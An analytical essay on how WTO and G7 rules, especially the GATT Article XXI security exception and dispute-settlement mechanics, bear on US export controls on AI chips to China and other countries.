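Chips are goods, so the GATT covers their export. Renting computing power from a data centre is a service and comes under the GATS. A limit on remote access could fall under either agreement or both. In *EC – Bananas III* (1997), the Appellate Body held that one measure can affect trade in both goods and services, and that the GATT can then apply to its effect on goods and the GATS to its effect on services.

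The American rule of November 2026 mainly restricts goods, because BIS licenses the supply of chips to data centres rather than the rental of compute. China could therefore challenge it under Article XI:1 in much the same way as a limit on direct sales. The analysis might have been different if BIS had required cloud companies to get licences for the rentals themselves.

A challenge to such a rental rule would be harder to win, because GATS has no general ban on export restrictions like the one in GATT Article XI. Its main duties protect foreign services and their suppliers, and several apply only in sectors that a member has agreed to open. GATS gives much less protection to customers, such as a Chinese laboratory that can no longer rent chips in Malaysia.

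## The WTO security exception

If a panel found that American chip licences breach Article XI, the United States would defend them under Article XXI of the GATT, the security exception. The WTO agreements on services and intellectual property contain almost the same exception. Disputes about the exception are rare, but governments often rely on it. *The Unsettled Governance of the Dual-Use Items under Article XXI(b)(ii) GATT* (Svetlicinii and Su, 2024) cites a 2023 WTO report showing that members invoked Article XXI to justify 108, or 15%, of the trade restrictions they had notified.

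Paragraph (a) of the article lets a government withhold information if it considers disclosure contrary to its essential security interests. Paragraph (c) covers duties under the United Nations Charter. Export controls depend mainly on paragraph (b), which permits "any action which it considers necessary for the protection of its essential security interests". The action must also fall under one of three subparagraphs:

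- (i) actions relating to fissionable materials, such as uranium and plutonium, or the materials from which they come;
- (ii) actions relating to trade in "arms, ammunition and implements of war", or to trade in other goods "directly or indirectly for the purpose of supplying a military establishment";
- (iii) actions "taken in time of war or other emergency in international relations".

Subparagraph (i) is of little use for defending chip controls. It would be hard to argue that a control on ordinary data-centre chips relates to uranium, even though supercomputers can simulate nuclear explosions.

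### Who decides

Most of the argument about Article XXI concerns the words "which it considers". The United States reads them as applying to all of paragraph (b), so the government invoking the exception decides both whether its action is necessary and whether it fits a subparagraph. Trade lawyers call such a clause self-judging. According to Jaffe, the United States accepts that a panel has jurisdiction over disputes about the exception, but argues that the panel has no legal criteria for judging a government's view of its own security.

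The drafting history gives this reading some support. In the New York draft of 1947, the security exception was part of a longer list of general exceptions. *The Drafting History of GATT Article XXI* (2018), a post on a trade law blog, quotes the condition attached to that list, which ruled out any measure that was "a disguised restriction on international trade". A follow-up post notes that the draft lacked the word "considers". In Geneva later that year, negotiators moved the security exception into its own article, which omitted the condition and included "considers". An American document of September 1947 said members could now apply the security exceptions "as they themselves determine", according to *More GATT Article XXI Negotiating History* (2018).

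Other evidence supports the opposite reading. Ikeda (2021), in *A Proposed Interpretation of GATT Article XXI (b) (ii)*, recounts that the American delegation debated whether to reword the clause so that each government would also decide whether its action fell under a subparagraph, and voted against the change. One of the delegates told the other countries that the exception must not be so broad as to allow "measures which really have a commercial purpose". The vote is better evidence than the September document because the delegates were deciding this exact point, while the document describes the exceptions only in general terms.

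The American reading also faces a logical objection. If each government could decide for itself what falls under the subparagraphs, it could define pigs as fissionable materials, as the EU once remarked, and the subparagraphs would limit nothing.

### The Czechoslovak complaint of 1949

The first dispute about the exception closely resembled China's complaint about chips. In 1948 the United States began requiring licences for many exports to Europe. According to the WTO's case record, *Article XXI – United States Exports Restrictions*, an American official told Congress that shipments to Western Europe were "being licensed fairly freely" while those to Eastern Europe had been "carefully restricted". Czechoslovakia complained that this was discrimination. It argued that almost anything could add to a country's "war potential", and that the treaty referred only to military establishments.

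The United States replied that its controls affected only about 200 of 3,000 groups of goods and that officials examined each application. Svetlicinii and Su give the example of ball bearings that a buyer had declared were for farm machinery. American experts concluded from the bearings' size and precision that they were meant for aircraft or other military uses. The United States refused to name the goods it considered most strategic, citing its right to withhold information.

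GATT Contracting Parties' *Summary Record of the Twenty-Second Meeting* (1949) shows that the GATT's members rejected the complaint on 8 June 1949 by 17 votes to 1, with India, Lebanon and Syria abstaining. The 17 included the United States itself, the Netherlands and China, which the Nationalists still represented.

This vote is weaker evidence for the American view than its margin suggests, though supporters of that view often cite it. The British delegate did say that every country must have "the last resort on questions relating to its own security". But Pakistan's delegate voted against Czechoslovakia because the Czechoslovak case had not been proved, and Cuba's also complained of a lack of facts, which would hardly matter if nobody could review a security claim. The decision is one sentence long and gives no reasons. *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception* (2024), a law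 review article, examines government practice since 1949 and finds that it does not show the exception to be entirely self-judging.

### The four rulings since 2019

Panels first interpreted Article XXI in 2019. They have now done so in four sets of cases, counting one involving Saudi Arabia that concerned the identical exception in the intellectual property agreement.

| Case | Did the exception apply? | What happened to the ruling |
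|---|---|---|
| *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) | Yes | Members adopted it in April 2019, without an appeal |
| *Saudi Arabia – IPRs* (2020) | To some measures only | Saudi Arabia appealed, and the parties ended the dispute in 2022 |
| *US – Steel and Aluminium* (2022) | No | The United States appealed in January 2023 |
| *US – Origin Marking* (2022) | No | The United States appealed in January 2023 |

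The WTO's Appellate Body has had too few members to hear appeals since December 2019, so only the Russian ruling became binding on the parties. The other rulings are still the best guide to how a panel would reason about export controls on chips.

The Russian case arose from the conflict that began in 2014, when Russia seized Crimea. From January 2016, Ukraine could no longer send goods bound for Kazakhstan across its border with Russia by road or rail, according to the WTO panel's report, *Russia – Measures Concerning Traffic in Transit* (2019). Russia invoked subparagraph (iii) and said the panel had no power to examine the matter further. The United States largely supported Russia's position.

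The panel disagreed. It held that a panel decides objectively whether the facts fit the subparagraph, while the government chooses which essential security interests to protect and how. An emergency can be an armed conflict, a latent armed conflict, a "heightened tension or crisis", or general instability in or around a state. The government must act in good faith and cannot relabel a trade interest as a security one. It must describe the security interest well enough to be believed, and in more detail the further the emergency is from armed conflict. Its measures must also be at least plausible as a way to protect that interest.

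Russia met this test easily. The United Nations General Assembly had recognised the conflict with Ukraine as armed, and the panel found Russia's account of its security interests "minimally satisfactory", even though Russia had described the emergency only through a hypothetical example. The last step of the test is undemanding. *Separating the political from the economic* (Crivelli and Pinchis-Paulsen, 2021) calls the panel's assessment of plausibility circular and argues that economic analysis required a stricter one.

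The Saudi case shows that a government can still fail that step. Saudi Arabia cut ties with Qatar in 2017, accusing it of supporting terrorism. The Saudi government made it very hard for Qataris to travel to the country or hire lawyers there, so a Qatari television network could not defend its rights in Saudi courts. Saudi authorities also refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated the network's programmes on a large scale. The panel accepted that there was an emergency and that avoiding contact with Qataris could plausibly protect Saudi security. But it found no plausible connection between Saudi security and the refusal to prosecute, which also harmed companies from other countries whose programmes the broadcaster had pirated.

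In *US – Steel and Aluminium*, China, Norway, Switzerland and Turkey challenged President Trump's 2018 tariffs on the two metals. The United States argued that its defence and critical infrastructure needed healthy domestic producers, and that a worldwide glut was driving those producers out of business. The panels found that the tariffs broke GATT rules. They held that an emergency must be comparable to war in its gravity for international relations, and that the metal glut did not meet that standard.

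*US – Origin Marking* concerned an American rule that goods made in Hong Kong carry the label "China". The United States adopted the rule after China imposed a national security law on the city in 2020. It at first refused to say which subparagraph of the security exception it relied on, but when the panel insisted, it said that its evidence related "most naturally" to subparagraph (iii). The panel took the American concerns about human rights in Hong Kong seriously, but found that they had not led to "a breakdown or near-breakdown in the relations between states".

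Most members that have taken part in these cases accept some review. In the Saudi dispute, Brazil, Canada, China, the EU, Japan, Norway and Singapore agreed that the panel should first decide whether a measure broke the rules and only then turn to the exception. Only the United States objected, because it wanted the panel only to note that Saudi Arabia had invoked the exception. If a panel followed the majority's order in a dispute over chips, China could obtain a formal finding that the licences breach Article XI even if the United States then won on security.

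A practical argument for the American view is that trade specialists have no access to intelligence and are poorly placed to tell a government how dangerous a rival is. But the panels leave that judgement to the government. They have mainly tested whether an emergency existed, which they could establish from public facts, and whether the measure was plausibly related to it. In a real security crisis, the two approaches would usually give the same result. They differ over measures like the steel tariffs, where the American view would let a government escape any WTO rule by citing security.

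### Is there an emergency between the United States and China?

Under the 2022 rulings, the United States would struggle to defend its chip controls under subparagraph (iii). Relations with China are tense but do not amount to a near-breakdown, since in 2026 the two governments held trade talks, extended their truce on export controls and allowed sales of some advanced chips.

A panel might still prefer the broader definition from the Russian case, the only one WTO members have adopted. *The Russia - Traffic in Transit Panel Report* (2019), a blog post written just after that ruling, argued that the United States was already in a state of "heightened tension or crisis", though its author expected few to agree. Even on that definition, the United States would have to explain its security interests in some detail because the situation is far from armed conflict, though a blockade of Taiwan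 would immediately change that.

### Supplying a military establishment

Subparagraph (ii) looks more promising because it applies in peacetime. The *Origin Marking* panel observed that subparagraphs (i) and (ii), unlike (iii), do not depend on how grave a situation is. Jaffe therefore advises the United States to rely on subparagraph (ii) as well. No panel has ever applied it, so its limits are unsettled.

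"Implements of war" probably does not cover ordinary AI chips. Ikeda takes the phrase to mean items designed or mainly used for military purposes, like the arms and ammunition listed alongside it. On this reading, it includes a semiconductor built to a military specification but not a powerful commercial one. Svetlicinii and Su consider the distinction practical but find no basis for it in the treaty's wording. They agree that an ordinary chip can fall under the second half of the subparagraph, which covers other goods if they are traded to supply a military establishment.

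The words "directly or indirectly" in that second half come from an argument about iron ore. In 1947 Australia recalled that it had banned ore exports to Japan before the war, fearing military use. The ore would have gone first to ordinary smelters, and the Australians doubted that a smelter counted as a military establishment. They proposed an exception for whatever a country thought necessary to its "long term plans for defence or security". The United States objected that this could justify restricting "almost anything in the world". The negotiators instead added "directly or indirectly" to cover goods that reach an army after several steps.

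Ikeda proposes three criteria for deciding whether a control fits this half of the subparagraph:

1. How likely is it that the restricted goods would reach a military establishment?
2. How militarily sensitive are they, and how limited are their other uses?
3. Is there military tension involving the country that restricts them?

The government does not have to be certain that the goods will supply a military, since few exporters admit that they are supplying a hostile army. A panel would judge the government's aim mainly from how it designed the control. Suppose a government blocks a sale of semiconductors to a wholesaler that regularly supplies a military factory. Ikeda would accept this even without proof of where the particular shipment was going. The exception does not apply if an official blocks a sale to a local Netflix data centre because he dislikes the company.

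Ikeda's third criterion, tension, is the weakest because subparagraph (ii) does not mention it. If a panel required a high level of tension, the test would start to resemble the emergency test in subparagraph (iii). Tension is more useful as evidence than as a requirement, since a concern about supplying a foreign military is more believable when the country is a likely adversary than when it is friendly.

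Svetlicinii and Su give more weight to the purpose of the trade. They argue that a government must show that the trade is intended to supply a military, and that it had reason to believe this when it imposed the restriction. They would apply the test at two stages. To put a product on a control list, a government would need evidence only that the product could have military uses. To refuse a licence, it would need grounds to think that the particular shipment was meant for a military.

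They doubt that panels could enforce the second part, because a government can withhold its evidence under paragraph (a). In the Russian case, Canada described the resulting standard of proof as "low but not non-existent". A panel might accept a chip's potential usefulness to an army as proof that a buyer meant to supply an army. If so, subparagraph (ii) would protect almost any control on dual-use goods, including many controls whose purpose is mainly commercial.

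### Three chip sales

Suppose BIS refuses a licence for 500 Nvidia H200s because the buyer, a Chinese distributor, regularly sells servers to the People's Liberation Army. The H200 is a commercial product, so it is not an implement of war. But the distributor's record makes it likely that the chips would go to the military, and the word "indirectly" covers sales through a middleman. The United States would probably win a dispute over this refusal, even if it kept some of its intelligence secret. China could defend its own ban on dual-use exports to American military users in the same way.

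The case is harder if the buyer is a Chinese cloud company that rents chips to online shops, universities and software firms. The United States could point to China's policy of encouraging private companies to supply the army. Jaffe also cites reports that Chinese military bodies have obtained commercial Nvidia chips, and thinks this would probably bring even a ban on ordinary chips within subparagraph (ii). But the reports show only that some chips reached the military, not that this company bought its chips to supply it.

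Iron ore is an imperfect precedent for AI compute. Ikeda notes that in Japan's plan for 1939, the army and navy needed 1.43 million tons of steel, compared with 1.27 million for general civilian use, so more than half of the combined demand was military. To rely on the comparison, the United States would need some evidence that military users take a substantial share of China's AI compute, or that their share is unusually dangerous.

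The design of the rules would therefore matter a great deal. A case-by-case review that asks who will use the chips is easier to defend than a presumption of refusal for a whole country. The November 2026 exemption for recommender systems also helps, because it suggests that BIS tried to leave harmless business alone. Statements about keeping America's technological lead make the rules harder to defend. A plan to hold back another country's whole AI industry, in case it one day affects the military balance, looks very like the "long term plans" that the negotiators rejected in 1947.

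The third sale is to a locally owned data centre in Malaysia or Brazil, which has needed a licence since November 2026. The United States has no emergency in its relations with either country, and neither country's army is the concern. The case for control is that the chips might be diverted to China and then to the Chinese military. Svetlicinii and Su note that the word "indirectly" allows subparagraph (ii) to cover a wide range of re-exports.

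But each extra step makes military supply less likely. Suppose, with invented figures, that 20% of the chips sent to a country end up in China, and that 10% of those reach a military user. Only 2% of the original chips (0.20 × 0.10) would then supply the Chinese military. That might justify asking where chips are going, but it would hardly justify refusing most sales. The United States would also need evidence for each country, because trade statistics that suggest large-scale smuggling through Malaysia and Indonesia are not evidence of smuggling through Brazil.

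A Malaysian complaint would probably focus on the exemption for American-owned data centres. The exemption fits the security purpose if BIS has evidence that American owners are less likely to divert chips, but without that evidence a panel could treat the exemption as a sign of bad faith.

### Security for sale

The sales of H200s in return for 25% of the proceeds would also give China a new argument. It could question whether the United States considers it necessary to keep advanced chips from China when it allows these sales, even to firms that the Pentagon designates as Chinese military companies.

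Ikeda's reading of "necessary" supports this objection. Under the GATT's general exceptions, a measure is necessary only if no equally effective measure would restrict trade less. Article XXI leaves that judgement to the government, but the government must actually have made it. Ikeda argues that a government that designed a control to gain a trade advantage probably did not consider that design necessary for its security.

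The United States can reasonably reply that the exception does not require a government to block every risky sale, and that officials can decide an older chip is now safe enough to export while a newer one is not. The H200 is far less powerful than the Blackwell chips that remain restricted, and BIS still reviews each application. A government that relaxes a control when circumstances change has not admitted that the control was a pretext. If relaxing a control counted as evidence of pretext, governments would have a reason never to relax one.

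This reply works well for the ban on Blackwell chips. It works less well if BIS refuses to license an H200 sale to one Chinese firm but approves a sale to a similar one, and it does not explain the fee. A panel could separate the two questions, as the Saudi panel did, and accept the licences but not the fee. But the United States collects the fee as an import tariff, so a government that wanted to end it would have to challenge the tariff as well as the export licences. Ikeda also points out that if a panel found that money had distorted the controls, the United States would only have to redesign them for security reasons alone. It could therefore comply by dropping the fee and refusing the sales.

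## What WTO disputes and negotiations can deliver

A WTO ruling against the American chip controls would not directly get China any chips. The losing government is supposed to change its measure. If it refuses, the winner may raise tariffs or withdraw other trade benefits of equal value. The WTO does not collect fines or order compensation for sales already lost.

### From complaint to retaliation

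| Stage | Time the rules allow | Can the accused government stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | 60 days | No |
| Request for a panel | Two meetings of the membership | Only the first request |
| Panel hearings and report | 6 to 9 months | No |
| Adoption of the report | 60 days | Only by appealing |
| Appeal | 60 to 90 days | Yes, since December 2019 |
| Time to comply | Usually up to 15 months | No |
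| Arbitration on the amount of retaliation | 60 days | No |

Most stages of a WTO dispute overrun their time limits. In *Saving the WTO from the national security exception*, Maruyama and Wolff (2023), both former general counsels of the US Trade Representative, estimate that a full dispute takes three to five years. The United States revised its chip rules repeatedly in the four years after October 2022, so a ruling could easily concern thresholds that no longer applied.

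The accused government can delay a panel once. On 24 November 2026 the United States refused Brazil's first request for a panel on new American tariffs, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel will go ahead unless WTO members, including Brazil, decide by consensus to stop it. The same rule applies to adopting a panel's report, the step that makes the report binding. Under the old GATT a losing government could veto the report, and the WTO's founders, including the United States, wanted to end that.

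A government that loses before a WTO panel can once again block the ruling by appealing it. The Appellate Body should have seven members and needs three to hear a case, but the United States has blocked all new appointments, and the body has not functioned since December 2019. Governments can still file appeals, and a panel report cannot become binding while an appeal is pending. Maruyama and Wolff counted 15 of these "appeals into the void" by January 2023. If China won a panel ruling on chips, the United States could block it in the same way.

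On 24 November 2026 Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members and for the 102nd time, that the WTO start filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. The United States again refused. It says the Appellate Body created rights and obligations that members never agreed to, and has listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Maruyama and Wolff think the security rulings have added another obstacle, because the United States is unlikely to accept binding decisions again while panels can review security measures. The dispute over security therefore also weakens the enforcement of ordinary trade rules.

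A panel report can still be useful in negotiations. A panel ruled in July 2026 on Turkish restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles, and both governments have since asked the WTO to postpone adopting the report while they look for a settlement. But a report can help in this way only if both sides want to settle.

### The interim appeal arrangement

In 2020 a group of WTO members set up a substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). If both sides in a dispute belong to it, the loser can appeal to three arbitrators, whose decision is binding. Its members include the EU, China, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil, as well as Britain and Malaysia, which joined in 2025. The United States is not a member.

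China and Malaysia therefore cannot use the MPIA against American chip controls. But China could use it against Japanese or Dutch licences for chipmaking machines, because Japan is a member and the EU's membership covers the Netherlands. Japan and the Netherlands, which tightened their controls partly under American pressure, could thus face a binding ruling that the United States can avoid. The EU and Japan could also use the MPIA to challenge China's rare-earth licences.

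### Japan, South Korea and the chip chemicals

An earlier dispute over security licences in the chip industry reached the panel stage at the WTO. In July 2019 Japan began requiring a separate licence for each shipment to South Korea of three materials: hydrogen fluoride, which chipmakers use for etching and cleaning; photoresists; and fluorinated polyimide, a plastic film material for displays. In August Japan also removed South Korea from its list of trusted destinations.

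Japan cited security and said that South Korea's export controls were inadequate. South Korea saw the licences as retaliation for its Supreme Court's 2018 rulings ordering Japanese companies to compensate Koreans they had used as forced labourers during the Second World War.

South Korea filed its WTO complaint against Japan in September 2019. After two rounds of consultations failed, it suspended the complaint in November as part of a truce that also saved the two countries' agreement to share military intelligence. It revived the case in June 2020 because Japan had kept the licensing requirements. Japan blocked the first request for a panel, and the WTO established one on 29 July after a second request, but nobody appointed the panellists.

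The settlement came from outside the WTO. In March 2023 a new South Korean government proposed that a Korean foundation should pay the forced labourers, and it suspended its WTO complaint the same day. Later that month Japan lifted the special licensing for the three materials and South Korea withdrew the case. Japan restored South Korea to the trusted list in July.

The effects on trade varied by material. South Korea's imports of Japanese hydrogen fluoride fell from about $67 million in 2018 to about $9 million in 2020, as its chipmakers turned to domestic and other foreign suppliers. Photoresists were much harder to replace, and Japan still supplied roughly three-quarters of South Korea's imports in 2022, compared with more than nine-tenths in 2018. Korean chip factories kept running throughout. Japan's hydrogen fluoride producers lost most of their South Korean market and did not regain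 it after the licensing requirements ended.

South Korea could offer to suspend its complaint against Japan in 2019 and to withdraw it in 2023, which probably made both deals a little easier. But the decisive concession concerned forced labour, and both countries were also American allies with a common interest in defence against North Korea. The United States and China have no such shared interest to push them towards a settlement.

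### Rebalancing instead of judging

Some trade lawyers propose an approach called rebalancing, in which WTO panels would no longer rule on whether a security measure is justified. The government that imposed the measure could keep it, but countries that lost trade could withdraw trade benefits of equal value.

The idea has a basis in the non-violation complaint, a little-used part of the GATT. A member can bring one against a measure that breaks no rule but takes away a benefit the member had reason to expect. Maruyama and Wolff found support for this use in the 1947 drafting records. Asked whether the security exception would leave an injured country without a remedy, the American delegate John Leddy answered that the country could not claim a violation but should still have "redress of some kind".

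Maruyama and Wolff offer two versions. In the first, a panel has 60 days to reach a preliminary finding on whether the measure harmed the complainant's trade and by how much. The governments then negotiate compensation, and if they can't agree, the injured government can withdraw concessions of equal value. The second version resembles the GATT procedure for raising a tariff that a country had promised to keep low. The injured government negotiates for perhaps 60 days and then retaliates without a panel ruling. A panel reviews the retaliation only if the other government says it is excessive.

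Lamp (2019) reached a similar position in *At the Vanishing Point of Law*, drawing on the tariff wars of President Trump's first term. Lamp argues that the WTO could no longer hope to resolve such disputes, but could reduce tensions by giving governments a framework for rebalancing their obligations. Maruyama and Wolff are more ambitious, since they also expect the prospect of retaliation to deter governments from misusing the exception.

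The Biden administration proposed its own version in December 2024, quoted in the IELP Blog's *The U.S. Proposal on How to Handle Disputes on Essential Security Measures* (2024). The complainant would not challenge the respondent's security claim, the respondent would not contest the harm, and an arbitrator would set the amount. The complainant could then suspend tariff concessions up to that amount if it had not already retaliated. The post describes the procedure's speed as an advantage but raises the question of whether the United States was ready for all the arbitrations that might follow.

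Rebalancing would take months, whereas a ruling takes years, and panels would not have to judge secret intelligence. It would also remove an odd incentive in the current case law for governments to act more aggressively. Maruyama and Wolff point out that the United States might have won the dispute over Hong Kong labels if it had been more aggressive towards China, because a panel could then have found an emergency.

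Retaliation would restrain chip controls much less than it would restrain tariffs. It can cancel the economic gain that a government seeks when it uses security as a pretext to protect its steelmakers. But a government that restricts chips has already accepted billions of dollars in lost sales. Further losses for its farmers or aircraft makers might provoke opposition at home, but they would not change its view of the military risk.

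Measuring the harm would also be difficult. If an arbitrator accepted Huang's estimate of the Chinese market and subtracted Nvidia's licensed sales, the lost trade would be about $90 billion a year. China could then retaliate against trade equal to nearly two-thirds of American goods exports to China in 2024, which totaled roughly $140 billion. An arbitrator who believed that Beijing would have kept most of the chips out anyway might allow only a small fraction of that amount.

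Trade value is a poor measure of the harm. China keeps the money it does not spend on chips but loses the AI systems it could have built with them. Maruyama and Wolff describe their second version in terms of import restrictions. In that case an exporting country loses sales, and a tariff on the other side's goods can roughly match the loss. They do not explain how to adapt this version to a country that cannot buy something.

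Minerals raise the opposite problem, because a few million dollars' worth of gallium can keep a very expensive factory running. China could therefore do enormous damage by restricting minerals while staying within its permitted amount of retaliation. The 2024 proposal would avoid this by limiting retaliation to tariffs. But China could keep its mineral controls by calling them security measures, and the United States could then rebalance in response.

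Maruyama and Wolff answer that large trading powers already retaliate without permission, citing China's response to American technology controls. Rebalancing would at least limit the amount of retaliation. That is a fair defence for tariffs, but for chips and minerals, rebalancing would mostly give legal approval to retaliation that China and the United States already practise, and the limit would be hard to calculate.

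### How many votes a new rule needs

Members could also change the rules themselves. The WTO's founding agreement sets a different threshold for each kind of decision:

| Decision | Formal requirement | With 166 members |
|---|---|---:|
| Authoritative interpretation of an existing rule | Three-quarters of members | 125 |
| Waiver, a temporary release from a rule | Three-quarters of members | 125 |
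| Adding a plurilateral agreement to the WTO's treaties | Consensus | No objection |
| Amending the most-favoured-nation rule | Acceptance by every member | 166 |

Members almost always seek consensus, even where the treaty allows a vote. They also may not use an interpretation to get around the rules on amendments, so opponents have a legal argument against an interpretation that changes a rule too much.

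A plurilateral agreement binds only the members that sign it. The WTO treaties list these agreements in Annex 4, and a single country can block a new one from being added. India has blocked an agreement on making investment easier. The African, Caribbean and Pacific group also opposes plurilaterals, although two-thirds of its members have joined the investment agreement (Trade β Blog, *Some thinking on WTO reform is not as joined up as*, 2026).

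China could therefore block the addition of a chip agreement to Annex 4. Even with such an agreement in place, suppliers would need either the security exception or a waiver to legally restrict exports to outsiders, because an agreement among suppliers cannot take away other members' rights under the GATT.

### The conflict diamonds waiver

The WTO once gave a waiver to a club that restricts trade with outsiders. Under the Kimberley Process, which began in 2003, participants may trade rough diamonds only with one another, and governments must certify that the diamonds in each shipment have not financed rebel groups. Refusing to trade with non-participants is hard to reconcile with the WTO's ban on export restrictions and its requirement to treat members equally.

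Eleven WTO members, including the United States, Japan and Sierra Leone, asked for a waiver for the diamond controls. The General Council, which runs the WTO between ministerial conferences, granted it in May 2003, and members have since renewed it several times. The decision's stated purpose was legal certainty, and it left open whether the controls needed a waiver at all, since one of the GATT's exceptions might already have covered them.

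A club for advanced chips could seek a similar waiver, but it would lack the conditions that made the diamond waiver easy to grant. The United Nations had backed the diamond scheme, and nearly every important producer and trader, including China, took part. An excluded country could join by adopting the required controls. The American chip rules exclude China because of what it might do with the chips, and no certificate currently lifts that exclusion. Exporters of AI chips would have to win 125 votes over China's opposition or design a club that China could in principle join.

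### Reform talks in 2025 and 2026

The United States has asked for changes that would make its chip controls harder to challenge. In December 2025 the United States (2025) told other members that the most-favoured-nation rule belonged to an era when economies were converging, and that countries must now "be able to treat different trading partners differently". It also said the WTO had no competence on economic security, because such discussions require trust and confidentiality that 166 governments cannot provide. The United States, which imposes most of the chip controls, therefore does not want to coordinate them at the WTO.

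In March, the United States set out its proposal in a second paper, *Further Perspectives on WTO Reform* (2026). Members would adopt the American reading of the security exception as an authoritative interpretation, and a panel could only note that a government had invoked the exception. The proposal does not mention rebalancing, which was part of the earlier offer. The IELP Blog's *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (2026) asked whether the Trump administration still accepted it. Without rebalancing, an injured country would have no remedy.

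The interpretation has little chance of reaching 125 votes. China and the African Group want stricter regulation of security measures, according to *MC14 in Yaoundé* (Naidu, 2026), a comparison of members' proposals written for the South Centre, a think tank of developing countries. The African Group has more than 42 members, enough to defeat the interpretation on its own. China also defends the most-favoured-nation rule as the WTO's bedrock.

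The American position on plurilateral agreements has more support. The March paper suggested that groups of members could apply an agreement among themselves for about five years before asking the rest to admit it. The agreement would then enter the WTO's treaties automatically if its participants accounted for an agreed share of trade in the products concerned. The EU and Britain also want to stop single countries from blocking such agreements, and China would accept flexible ones with safeguards. But India and the African Group insist on full consensus.

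Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, from 26 to 30 March 2026 and could not agree even on a plan for further talks (Spisak, 2026, *WTO reform after Yaoundé*). Brazil and Turkey blocked a longer extension of the ban on customs duties for electronic transmissions, and the ban, in place since 1998, lapsed. The United States refused to endorse the reform statement without that extension, while India opposed a substantive work plan. Ministers barely discussed export restrictions.

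Sixty-six members, including the EU and China but not the United States, decided to apply an agreement on electronic commerce among themselves after India blocked its formal adoption. This looks much like the American idea of an interim agreement. Yet Trade β Blog's *General Council chair acknowledges WTO reform schedule is ‘overloaded’* (2026) reported that the United States criticised the Director-General at the General Council in October for accepting the deposit of the agreement, and that the EU defended her.

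The General Council's meetings since Yaoundé have produced procedural steps but little agreement. Kanth (2026) writes in *Trade* that in May the council's new chair, Clare Kelly of New Zealand, reported no progress on reform. In June members appointed four ambassadors to lead talks on decision-making, development, fair competition and basic principles such as non-discrimination. By 23 October members were still discussing how to organise the talks, and one expert called the ambassadors' reports "soul destroying" in Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026).

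Separate talks on disputes have gone back to an early stage, with information sessions on subjects such as making panel reports final. That reform would end appeals into the void, but it needs American consent. The WTO reported that no negotiating area had returned to substantive negotiations by 30 November, when the Director-General complained of slow progress. Another reform session was due on 9 December, and a General Council meeting was due later that month.

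### What committees can still do

Members can use the WTO's committees without a judge's ruling or a new treaty. In the Council for Trade in Goods, a member can raise another government's measure as a "trade concern", ask for an explanation, and return to it at later meetings with other affected members. Members raised 241 concerns there between 1995 and May 2026 and have reported 35% of them as fully or partly resolved, according to the WTO's *Goods Council agrees to modernize notification reporting, reviews trade concerns* (2026). Those concerns range from labels to tariffs, and the figure does not show how often the questioning led to the solution.

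Malaysia could use this procedure to ask why American-owned data centres are exempt from the November 2026 licence requirement, and Brazil could join in. The United States might answer only that the matter concerns its security. But it could answer questions about how the rule works, such as which records an importer must keep, without defending the rule or revealing intelligence.

Committees also depend on members to notify their measures, and many do not, even on less sensitive subjects. By the last subsidy committee meeting of 2025, 113 members had not submitted that year's subsidy report. In its March paper, the United States proposed that members harmed by an unnotified measure should have "immediate recourse" against it once the member responsible has had a chance to correct the omission. If that principle applied to export restrictions, it would put pressure on the United States to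 notify its own chip controls.

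## What the G7 can and cannot coordinate

G7 members can only promise one another to use their own laws in similar ways. After 2022 they did this with export controls on Russia, with some success. They have made no comparable promise about selling chips to China.

### From a draft to national law

As G7 president, France set four priorities at the first trade ministers' meeting of 2026, and export controls were not among them. The priorities were industrial overcapacity, resilient supply chains, reform of the trading system and online trade, according to the French Foreign Ministry's *First Trade Ministers' Meeting Under the French G7 Presidency*.

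Officials then negotiate the texts that leaders will issue. The leaders' personal representatives, known as sherpas, do most of this work before the summit. As the Evian summit opened, France was still pressing its partners to agree on a critical minerals statement, according to Gulf Today's *G7 leaders back Ukraine, plan greater pressure on Russia* (2026). The G7 does not vote on these texts, so a government that dislikes a sentence can hold out until the others weaken or remove it.

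G7 leaders often reuse what their ministers have already agreed. In Paris on 6 May 2026, the trade ministers promised to look for weak points in strategic sectors and to address "the risk of technology leakage". Six weeks later, the leaders repeated this promise word for word in their *Leaders' statement for a more balanced durable resilient growth* (2026).

After the summit, working groups of officials may take up the subject, but each member still has to write any promise made there into its own law. In June 2024, for example, Canada added advanced semiconductors and quantum computing to its Export Control List. The EU has to amend its common list through a separate procedure.

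### The wording from 2023 to 2026

The G7 gave its strongest endorsement of export controls on 4 April 2023, when its trade ministers, meeting virtually, called them "a fundamental policy tool" for stopping the diversion of militarily important technology. They also named microelectronics as a field for cooperation. WorldECR's *G7 ministers vow to close ranks on export controls, thwart tech 'coercion'* (2023) described China as the main target, although the ministers did not name it. Japan, which held the presidency, had just announced its own controls on chipmaking technology, so the ministers were endorsing a decision that one member had already made.

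| Text | Position on export controls |
|---|---|
| Trade ministers, April 2023 | "A fundamental policy tool"; cooperation on microelectronics is important |
| Leaders, Hiroshima, May 2023 | Share information "as appropriate" and align approaches "where feasible" |
| Trade ministers, October 2023 | No endorsement; concern about new controls on critical minerals |
| Leaders, Apulia, June 2024 | Strengthen controls as technology develops; the export control regimes have a "central role" |
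| Trade ministers, May 2026 | No endorsement; concern about "arbitrary export restrictions" |
| Leaders, Evian, June 2026 | Coordinate on "policy measures for technology control", in a text on minerals |

At Hiroshima the G7 leaders gave more detail than their ministers had, and more qualifications. They wanted to control only a "clearly defined, narrow set of sensitive technologies", without unduly affecting other trade. They would take further action on exports "where necessary" and in a way "corresponding to the circumstances of each country", so a government could decide that its own circumstances required no action.

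By October 2023 the G7 had begun to shift its emphasis from its members' own export controls to other countries' restrictions. The trade ministers, meeting in Osaka-Sakai, no longer endorsed export controls and instead criticised recent controls on critical minerals, which China had begun to impose that summer. The 2026 texts continue in this direction. The word "arbitrary" lets the members condemn Chinese mineral licences without condemning American chip licences. But they have not defined it, and China could use it just as easily against the United States.

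The new wording does not prove that the members had turned against export controls. The EU extended its own control list in both 2025 and 2026. The Evian summit also took place during a crisis over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, and the appeal in the leaders' growth statement against arbitrary export restrictions was mainly about energy. The members may also have found it hard to describe a common policy on chips while the United States was licensing H200 sales to China for a fee.

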